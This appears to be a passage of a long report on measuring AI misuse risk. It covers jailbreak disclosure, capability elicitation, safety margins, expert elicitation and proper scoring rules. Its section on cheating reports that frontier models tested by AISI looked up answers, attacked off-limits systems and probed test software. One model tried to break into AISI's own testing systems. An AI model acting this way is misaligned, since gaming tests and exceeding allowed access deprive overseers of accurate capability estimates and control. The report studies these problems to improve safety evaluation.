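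Confidentiality terms hide many of the failures that testers find. Anthropic's bounty program for chemical, biological and nuclear risks bars participants from revealing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them. OpenAI's equivalent program requires participants to keep all prompts, findings and communications confidential. Some secrecy is necessary, because a jailbreak made public before it is fixed can help attackers. But permanent secrecy can keep the jailbreak from governments and from other companies whose models have the same weakness.

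Secrecy also skews the public's view of safeguards. A company can announce that testers found nothing, while testers who did find something may have to stay silent. Jailbreaks posted online make safeguards look weaker than they are, because people rarely post failed attempts. Davies observed that breaking models looks very easy on social media but can look very hard in companies' own papers.

Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from even acknowledging a report. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed what is now SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. The company may have feared liability, or no one may have read the email. SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Meta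 either exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws or have no such program.

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers who use it aren't paid, but they don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and can publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the program for chemical, biological and nuclear risks stayed closed, though those risks are at least as serious. They conclude that the difference reflects how much outside pressure the company was under.

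Companies also decide whether outsiders can test a model before its release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. If companies allow tests more readily when they expect a good result, published outside tests will make safeguards look stronger than they typically are, even if every test is accurate.

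The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies' safety practices, found weaknesses in how all the leading developers assess risk. In its summer 2026 grades for risk assessment, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. A C+ indicates uneven quality and little outside input. The grades measure how well companies examine their models' risks, not how well their safeguards work. For example, FAR.AI found Google DeepMind's model far easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but all three companies received the same grade.

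Companies sometimes publicly rate their own safeguards as inadequate. In April, Anthropic held back Mythos-level models from general release until it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. In November, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, it also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Such a pause delays revenue, so it is stronger evidence of doubt than a caveat in a system card. It doesn't show that Anthropic had overrated its earlier safeguards, because more capable models may need better filters than current models do. Anthropic could also be underrating its filters and holding back models that would do little harm. AISI or FAR.AI could help settle the question by attacking the improved filters before the next release, if Anthropic gives them access.

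## Whether safety tests bring out a model's full capability

The more a model without safeguards could help a criminal, the stronger its safeguards need to be. A company that underestimates its model's abilities can therefore overrate its protection even if it knows exactly how often its safeguards fail. To avoid this, testers try to draw out a model's full abilities, a practice called capability elicitation.

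### How a dangerous-capability test works

In many of AISI's cyber tests, a model has to exploit weaknesses in a simulated computer system to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. The testers connect the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, see the results and choose its next step. They also limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) it can read and write. The score is the share of tasks in which the model finds the flag. The company that developed the model compares this score with a threshold and has promised stronger safeguards if the score is above it.

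A poor test setup can lower a model's score. Without a tool for running code, the model can't check whether its attack works. If it gets only one attempt, the test will usually miss anything it can do one time in five. If it runs out of tokens halfway through a promising attack, the testers record a failure. An unclear prompt can make it stop early or wait for instructions. Models may also refuse the task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 records of test runs and found both refusals and faulty use of tools.

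Testers can prevent many refusals by switching off the safeguards, as AISI did for Zero Energy. In one comparison of two simulated networks, AISI also gave the models internet access, which a capable human attacker would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do describes only one test setup unless it details how testers drew out that capability.

### How a model can cross a threshold without changing

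Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 20 of 100 hacking tasks. It gives a new model one attempt at each task, with 2 million tokens per attempt. The model solves five, so the company keeps its ordinary safeguards.

The company then repeats the test with 50 million tokens per attempt, and the same model solves 30. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, uses these success rates to illustrate how a larger token budget could take a model past a threshold. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so in this example each doubling adds about 5.4 points, and the model passes 20% at about 14 million tokens. In AISI's own tests with a 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on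 average and always less than $60, which almost any criminal could afford.

More attempts can also increase the share of tasks a model solves, unless it solves the same ones every time. If it had a 5% chance of solving each task per attempt, it would solve about 23% of the tasks at least once in five attempts.

### Measured gaps

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures how much the token budget matters. One of its measures is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' estimated time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Long tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the hardest ones first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30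 million tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared typical published inference compute budgets with much larger ones. The larger budgets helped considerably in mathematics and on difficult academic questions, but hardly at all in medicine. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems.

Scaffolds can affect test scores as much as tokens do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, but by only 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those runs are counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the gap isn't due only to how the scaffolds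 organized the work.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found much smaller effects in software engineering. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's simple scaffolds with the specialized ones Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models. The specialized scaffolds were not clearly better. One reason may be that the companies designed them for users who check in on the work. For example, GPT-5 often ended a run by offering further help, even though the test had no user to respond.

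| Test | What changed | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | Time horizon up from about 2 to 14 hours |
| McFadyen and colleagues, mathematics | 1 million to 10 million tokens | +11.7 points |
| McFadyen and colleagues, academic questions | 64,000 to 5 million tokens | +11.9 points |
| McFadyen and colleagues, software engineering | 16 million to 30 million tokens | +0.3 points |
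| McFadyen and colleagues, medicine | 16,000 to 10 million tokens | +0.3 points |
| Starace, general tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 | Worst to best scaffold | +28 points |
| METR, software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 million to 32 million tokens | Barely any change |

The software engineering tests already had large token budgets, which helps explain their small gains. AISI also thinks that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work. A model can do this when hacking, because an attack either works or doesn't, so tests with small budgets are especially likely to underestimate hacking ability. The problem may also be growing, because newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones did. The research group Epoch AI tested models on rebuilding software, a task that would take an engineer weeks. A recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models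 could not.

### Cheating on tests

A test can also give too high a score. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models AISI had checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests without being told to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were off limits, or probed the test software for the answer. The share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI detected these attempts with an automated monitor, which may have missed some.

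If testers don't notice that a model looked up the answer, they will credit it with a hacking skill it may not have. AISI therefore reads records of its runs before publishing capability results, and it knows of no published results inflated by cheating it missed. Asking the models about their cheating is unreliable, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Counting every run with cheating as a failure can make the score too low, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

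Some cheating is evidence of a dangerous ability. AISI once gave a model a hacking task that was impossible because of a setup error. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by writing code and running it on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. The model would have scored zero on the task, but a company deciding how closely to monitor it would want to know about the attempt.

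### Acting before danger is certain

A company can add stronger safeguards only if tests show that a model is dangerous, or add them unless tests show that it is safe. The two rules lead to different decisions when the evidence is unclear, as it was when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic's policy called for stricter protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. But the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had seen. Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, so it launched Opus 4 with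 those protections as a precaution, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic also wanted to practice using the new protections before it had to. The protections required extra computing and blocked some harmless requests, but *Activating ASL-3 protections* notes that Anthropic could remove them if further tests showed they weren't needed. Going without them when they were needed would have been a much harder mistake to undo.

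A requirement to act whenever danger can't be ruled out would, taken literally, apply to every model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, since nobody can be sure they have found the best way to draw them out. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem by exempting models that are "sufficiently far below" the threshold, but the company then has to decide how far is sufficient.

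One way to decide whether to add stronger safeguards is to compare their cost with the harm they would prevent. Suppose they would cost $10 million and would prevent $500 million of expected harm if the model is over the threshold. They are worth having if the chance that it is over exceeds 2%. A company that waited until it was 95% sure would leave the model underprotected whenever that chance was between 2% and 95%. If the safeguards cost $400 million, because they blocked much useful medical research, the company would need to be at least 80% sure.

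Evaluators can base that probability on more than one test. METR's estimate of 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol had a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, which rules out very little. METR still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far ahead of existing models. Using this other evidence was sensible, but it made the conclusion less independent because OpenAI had supplied those scores.

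### Sizing a safety margin

A safety margin makes a company act before the measured score reaches the threshold. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits the companies that sign it to such a margin. When they set it, they must consider abilities that tests may miss, the accuracy of similar past assessments, improvements to the model after testing, and possible failures of safeguards.

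AISI's results show how easily a margin can be too small. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a time horizon of 10 hours on hacking tasks, and its model's horizon is 2 hours when tested with 2.5 million tokens. Even this fivefold margin isn't enough, because the model's horizon would be 14 hours with 50 million tokens. The company would need a sevenfold margin just to account for the difference in token budget.

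The margin should cover how much more the most capable attacker the company means to guard against could get from the model than the test did. Suppose a model solves 18% of 100 hacking tasks with 10 million tokens, and attackers might use 100 million. At 5.4 points per doubling, the larger budget would add about 18 points. If better tools have usually added another 10, an attacker could reach 46%. With only 100 tasks, chance could also have made the test score 8 points too low, which would bring the total to 54%. A company with a threshold of 50% should therefore act on a score of 18%.

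Adding all three allowances is cautious, because an attack is unlikely to need all of them at once and better tools may reduce the tokens it takes. A company with enough past results could instead compare each earlier model's first score with the best score anyone later got from it. If the scores of 19 out of 20 models rose by 25 points or less, a 25-point margin would have been enough for those 19. But newer models gain more from large budgets, so margins based on older models may be too small.

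If a company sets its safety margin too large, it puts strict filters on harmless models. Better testing can often reduce the margin at little cost. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks, with a 50-million-token limit, would cost about $5,000 at AISI's average of $10 a run. The company would then know what the model can do within that token limit, and the margin wouldn't need to cover that uncertainty.

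### Tools released after launch

A model can become more capable after launch without being changed, because other people build better scaffolds for it. AISI found that in late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised average success on a software engineering test by almost 40% compared with a basic one. The gap later narrowed, which fits METR's finding that specialized scaffolds made little difference. AISI couldn't tell whether the gap would stay small.

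Such a gap can make a threshold seem much further away than it is. In early 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* extrapolated past results to estimate when models would solve 90% of the problems in that test. The estimate was around March 2026 with the best scaffolds and January 2028 with a simple one. A company that tested only with the simple scaffold could have planned on almost two extra years to prepare.

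Falling prices have a similar effect, since an attack that needs a billion tokens may be too expensive for most criminals this year and affordable the next. OpenAI's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do and calls for new assessments as techniques improve. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) suggests watching public leaderboards for new scaffolds that work well on similar models. A company can then add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, but not to one that people have already downloaded, so the original margin for a downloadable model has to allow for years of better tools.

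### When a high score overstates the danger

Success on a test doesn't always mean that a model could cause harm, because real attackers face obstacles that the test leaves out. For example, they may not know when the model is right. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's answers was correct, and in some runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. On the academic questions, repeated answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A hacker finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, but someone with ten recipes for a chemical weapon may have no safe way to find out which one is right.

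Automatic scoring can also accept work that people would reject. A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* cites a METR study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that had passed automated tests. A criminal wouldn't care about some of the reasons, such as breaking a project's conventions, but would care if the code didn't work properly.

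The obstacles are greatest for weapons that someone has to build. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic wrote that making such weapons takes skill as well as knowledge, often fails and frequently has bottlenecks. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But a workable plan can still fail in the laboratory. Suppose AI raises a beginner's chance of writing a good plan from 20% to 80%, but the project also requires four laboratory steps that each succeed only 30% of the time. The chance of completing the project rises from about 0.16% to 0.65%. That chance is still small, but it has quadrupled, which could matter a great deal if many people tried.

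These obstacles are a reason to estimate real-world harm separately, for example by having people attempt a harmless version of the task with and without AI, but they don't justify a weak test. A small token budget may happen to give a score closer to what criminals achieve today, but criminals can remove that limit for a few dollars, while the laboratory work would remain difficult.

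## Getting usable probabilities from experts

Capability tests measure what a model can do, but the chance that someone will cause harm with it also depends on attackers, targets and luck. For most AI-enabled threats, there are too few past cases to calculate that chance from, so organizations have to ask experts. Better questions and better ways of combining the answers can make their estimates more accurate, and can at least make some of them checkable.

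### Turning a claim into a question

No one can prove an AI company wrong when it says "our safeguards are strong", because it hasn't said what would count as weak. The claim becomes checkable if the company specifies the attacker, the attacker's budget, the time period and the outcome, and names someone outside the company to judge the result.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Our safeguards against hacking are strong" | "These attackers have a 10% chance of success" |
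| Attacker | Not stated | Three experienced outside testers with ordinary customer accounts |
| Budget | Not stated | $10,000 in model use |
| Period | Not stated | 30 days from January 11, 2027 |
| Outcome | Not stated | One method gets the model to complete at least 15 of 20 hacking tasks |
| Judge | Not stated | An outside laboratory that chooses the tasks and reruns the method |

One result won't show whether the 10% was right, but the company can ask the same question about each new model and compare the estimates with the results.

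*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) recommends asking for frequencies where possible, because people interpret them more consistently than probabilities. The company could ask, "If 100 such teams tried, how many would succeed?"

Experts can misread even carefully written questions. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists how much AI would help criminals create malware. Only seven answered every question. Follow-up conversations revealed that two experts had misread the question, so the researchers discarded their answers. Without those conversations, the answers would have looked like a disagreement about AI.

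### Cooke's classical model

Some experts judge uncertainty much better than others, but Hemming and colleagues cite conservation research that found nobody could pick out the reliable ones in advance. Roger Cooke's classical model therefore gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The World Health Organization has used it to estimate how much disease comes from contaminated food.

A panel of experts answers the questions the organization cares about, mixed with calibration questions from the same field. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains that the analysts know the answers to the calibration questions or will learn them during the study. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal calibration question as one whose answer nobody knows yet but will come out later. A panel on AI-enabled intrusion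 could estimate how many hours a new model will take to break into a network that AISI is about to test.

For each question, an expert usually gives three numbers: a low one that she thinks has a 5% chance of being above the true answer, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her low number, 45% between the low and middle numbers, 45% between the middle and high numbers, and 5% above the high number. The analysts compare these expected shares, pᵢ, with the actual shares, sᵢ, over N questions by calculating

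2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

Her statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the analysts also measure informativeness, which is higher when her ranges are narrow compared with all the plausible values. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* notes that even large changes in her numbers have a modest effect on this score. Her weight is proportional to her accuracy multiplied by her informativeness, or zero if her accuracy is below a cutoff.

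The table gives an example with 20 calibration questions and a cutoff of 0.05. The third column shows how many true answers fell in each of the four intervals, from below the low number to above the high number.

| Expert | Width of ranges, as a share of all plausible values | True answers in each interval | Accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 90% |
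| B | 50% | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 10% |
| C | 10% | 4, 5, 6, 5 | 0.001 | 1.76 | 0% |

Expert C sounds the most precise, but only 11 of the 20 true answers fell within C's ranges, when 18 should have. All 20 fell within B's ranges, which suggests B's ranges are too wide. Suppose the three experts put the chance of a successful attack on a hospital at 30%, 40% and 2%. A simple average gives 24%, while Cooke's weights give 31%.

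The model does not rely on experts' ratings of their own expertise. In one study of sea-level rise, panel members rated themselves, but the analysts did not use those ratings, according to *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*. An organization worried about self-assessment has reason to leave out such ratings too.

With only 20 questions, luck still affects an expert's score. A cutoff of 0.05 would remove about one perfectly calibrated expert in 20. The calibration questions also have to resemble the real ones. An expert who was good at predicting how GPT-5.6 Sol would do against a network may be much worse at predicting how its successors will do.

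### The IDEA protocol

Hemming and colleagues describe a cheaper procedure, IDEA ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), that experts can complete by email. Each expert studies the questions and privately makes a first estimate. A facilitator shows the experts everyone's answers, and they discuss the evidence and any differences in how they read the questions. Each expert then privately makes a second estimate, and an analyst combines the second estimates, for example by averaging them.

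The experts don't have to agree. They use the discussion to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and giving estimates privately makes it easier for a junior analyst to disagree with the chief security officer. Hemming and colleagues also suggest holding back background information until after the first round, because experts tend to stay close to any number they have seen.

To estimate a quantity, such as how many days a network will withstand an attack, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally her confidence that the true value lies within the range. Thinking about the extremes first keeps her from settling on a best guess and adding a small margin on each side.

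In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and discussion among participants improved them further. Some of the researchers who tested the protocol had also developed it, and the questions were about natural resources. But the result plausibly holds for security too, because the members of a panel rarely all make the same mistake.

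### Widening ranges and correcting bias

People often give ranges that are far too narrow. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini describes asking people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI's progress. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different that no outcome could fall within more than half of them.

One remedy is to have the expert divide 100% among all possible outcomes. Suppose a security chief is 90% sure that her network would hold out for 3 to 10 days. When she is asked to divide 100% among all possible durations, she gives 5% to less than a day, 15% to 1 to 3 days, 50% to 3 to 10 days, 20% to 10 to 30 days and 10% to anything longer. She now gives her original range only 50%. But the format doesn't remove overprecision. Moore and Healy's students also gave a probability for every possible quiz score,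 and their ranges were still too narrow.

Other techniques make experts look for reasons they might be wrong. In a premortem, team members imagine that their defense has already failed and write down how it happened. People who "consider the opposite" list the best reasons against their own estimates. Either technique can reveal a forgotten weakness, but not how far to change the estimate. A team that thinks of eight ways into its network might cut its confidence from 95% to 60% when 85% would have been right. A company could test whether premortems improve its ratings by having half its raters do one, then comparing both halves' ratings with the same red-team results.

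Calibration training has people answer practice questions, state their confidence and see how often they were right. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes it as especially important for panels on biological weapons, because biosecurity experts have no database of attacks comparable to the decades of incident data in cybersecurity. They therefore have to practice on other subjects, and Li's experiments suggest that a person's overconfidence on one task is a poor guide to their overconfidence on another. Training may also fix only part of the problem, since even the researchers in the Perceptronics report who study confidence had corrected only their average overconfidence. An organization should therefore test trained experts again on new questions from the field they will be judging, and repeat the test later to see whether any gain has lasted.

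### Estimates of AI-enabled cyber risk

Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol to estimate the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating and deploying malware. They told the experts the chance was 25% without AI. The experts put it at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks in a hacking test called Cybench. The lower estimates may partly reflect the 25% figure they had been given. The experts had just 15 minutes for each task, including discussion.

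A larger study from the same research group, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine experts about each step of a ransomware attack. The researchers reasoned that an expert whose estimate is far from the others' should usually give a wider range. The experts scored from 0.08 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 means that an expert's ranges always widened with distance from the group. Some were apparently just as confident when they disagreed with the group. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The researchers advised against basing decisions on the study's exact figures.

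In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the probability of five levels of harm from AI. Those who rated AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks gave, on average, a 21% chance of catastrophe by 2030, or 12% if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The researchers call these figures beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies.

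The wording of the question makes the 21% hard to interpret. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly severe damage to something like democracy. An expert who expected expensive ransomware and one who expected a biological attack could therefore give the same answer. The experts may also have imagined different efforts to reduce the risk, so the fall from 21% to 12% doesn't show how much any particular defense would help.

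Researchers are also using AI models as experts, because human panels are slow and expensive. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of five simulated experts predict how well AI agents had done on three hacking tests. With the two leading models they tried, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' average score would have given an error of 12 to 20 points. But the simulated experts' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. On one test, the panels were worst calibrated when an agent had outperformed all those the panel knew about. A company faces the same problem when it tries to predict what the next model will do to its network.

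The AI panels also helped find a badly worded question. Their estimates for part of a ransomware scenario differed from those of human experts, and Lorenz and Fritz traced the difference to an ambiguity about which conditions the experts should assume. After the researchers clarified the question, the estimates were consistent. Rerunning a human panel to fix one question could have taken months.

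Nobody has shown that any of these methods gives accurate estimates of real attacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, leaves open whether even superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, can usefully estimate how much an AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

### Confidence in safety cases

An AI company may also have to say how confident it is in a whole argument that its model is safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a safety case whose main claim is that releasing a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They suggest that a company could instead claim that the probability of harm above a stated number of dollars or deaths is no more than a stated percentage. This claim is weaker, but the company can have more confidence in it.

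They then calculated how sure the company would have to be of each part of the argument. If an argument has seven independent parts and fails when any one of them is false, the company's confidence in the whole is the product of its confidence in the parts. If the company is 95% confident in each part, its overall confidence is only about 70% (0.95⁷). To reach 95% overall, it would need about 99.3% for each part. Barrett and colleagues doubt that experts can justify confidence that high, especially for predictions. The seven parts were also only a small piece of a full safety case.

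The calculation is too pessimistic if the argument has backups. A company might argue that its model can't plan a serious attack, and separately that its monitoring would catch anyone who tried. Either argument would be enough on its own. As with layers of defense, the backup adds less if both arguments could fail for the same reason, such as relying on the same test of the model's abilities.

### The 2025 forecasts of biological risk

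The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. Its paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports the median expert's estimates.

| Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
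| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The 0.3% isn't an estimate of the risk without AI, because it allows for whatever the experts thought AI would be able to do. If an expert gives a chance q that AI will pass the virology test, and thinks the risk is r if it doesn't, her overall estimate should be

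q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r.

This can equal 0.3% only if q is at most 20%. Group medians don't have to fit the formula exactly, but these figures are what one would expect from people who thought AI was unlikely to pass the test soon.

OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey, though most participants had expected AI to do so only after 2030. Experts who had known this and stood by their own estimates should have put the overall risk closer to 1.5%.

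The forecast of when AI would pass the test could be checked and was wrong, but the estimates of epidemic risk are nearly impossible to check. The chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so one such year only slightly favors the lower figure. Favoring it by 20 to 1 would take about 250 epidemic-free years. The estimated benefit of safeguards is even harder to check, because nobody can observe the same year with and without them.

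Researchers can, however, test some of the steps that lead to an epidemic. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Some of the novices could use AI, and the others had only the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results.

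| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed the three main tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI. They expected it to more than double the novices' success rate, but it made no significant difference. The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But only 17 virologists took part, so their median could easily have been different. The models were also from summer 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what newer ones could do.

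Together, the two studies suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. An organization that corrected every expert estimate in the same direction would have made one of these errors worse.

Before seeing the laboratory results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, similar to the earlier panel's estimate, although o3 had already passed the virology test. They may not have known about o3, or they may have taken the test less seriously than the earlier experts did. After seeing the results, they lowered their estimate to 0.2%.

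### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities on many other tests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on a difficult mathematics test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

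These errors are related, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence that people always underestimate AI. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent speedup would last. It did, so everyone who had expected a slowdown was wrong about several tests at once. But forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close, and almost exact for the mathematics test that Todd misjudged. The main exception was Cybench, the most important of the tests for anyone defending a network, where AI scored 82% and the median forecast was 62%.

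A company that underestimates how fast attackers will improve will overrate its defense, even if it knows its own network perfectly. Suppose that in late 2025 a bank thought its network had a 90% chance of surviving 2026 if AI improved slowly and a 30% chance if it improved quickly. If the bank gave fast progress a 10% chance, its overall estimate would have been 84%. If the right forecast was even odds, the estimate should have been 60%, so the bank's error about AI progress would have made it 24 points too high.

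The bank could avoid much of this problem by rating its network against particular levels of attacker, as Murray and colleagues did with Cybench tasks. It might estimate a 95% chance that the network survives a month against the best open model, 70% against the best commercial model, and 30% against a model twice as capable. When a stronger model comes out, the bank can move to the lower figure the same day. It should then test that figure as soon as it can, because it made the estimate before anyone had seen such an attacker.

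## Scoring rules and other rewards for accurate self-assessment

If a bank states a 70% chance of surviving a month against the best commercial AI model, someone can check that claim. But the bank's customers would rather read 95%, so it needs a reason to state what it believes. A scoring rule, which is a formula that grades a forecast after the event, can supply one by letting an organization reward people whose forecasts score well. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating exactly what they believe.

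### The Brier score

The best-known scoring rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A team that reports a probability q of a breach scores (1 − q)² if the breach happens and q² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, a convention that most recent work follows, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

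Suppose the team believes the probability is p but reports q. Its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term depends only on what the team believes, so the team can't change it. The second term is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so reporting honestly gives the lowest expected score. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) splits the score into the same two parts.

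A team that believes the chance of a breach is 30% and reports 30% expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. If it reports 2%, it expects 0.210 + 0.28² = 0.288.

Squaring the difference is essential. If the score were the distance between forecast and outcome, the honest team would expect a score of 0.42 but could lower it to 0.30 by reporting that a breach was impossible.

An organization should pay each team according to its own score, preferably over many forecasts, rather than give a prize to the team with the lowest score each year. In the 70% of years without a breach, the team that reports 2% scores 0.0004 and an honest team scores 0.09, so the prize would usually go to the dishonest team.

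### Punishing near-certainty

The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes forecasters much more heavily if they call an event nearly impossible and turn out to be wrong.

| Reported chance of a breach | Brier score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 3.91 |
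| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

When a disaster happens, a team that gave it a 0.1% chance gets a Brier score hardly any worse than a team that said 2%, although the first estimate was 20 times lower. The logarithmic score separates the two more widely, so it is more useful for rare disasters. If NASA's managers had kept to their estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, and its engineers to 1 in 100, for all 135 flights, the managers' total Brier score would have been 2.00 and the engineers' 1.97, where lower is better. Their total logarithmic scores would have been 23.0 and 10.5.

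The penalty is so harsh that one reckless forecast of 0% would permanently ruin an otherwise excellent record. An organization could forbid forecasts below, say, 0.1%, but then anyone who believed the probability was lower couldn't report it.

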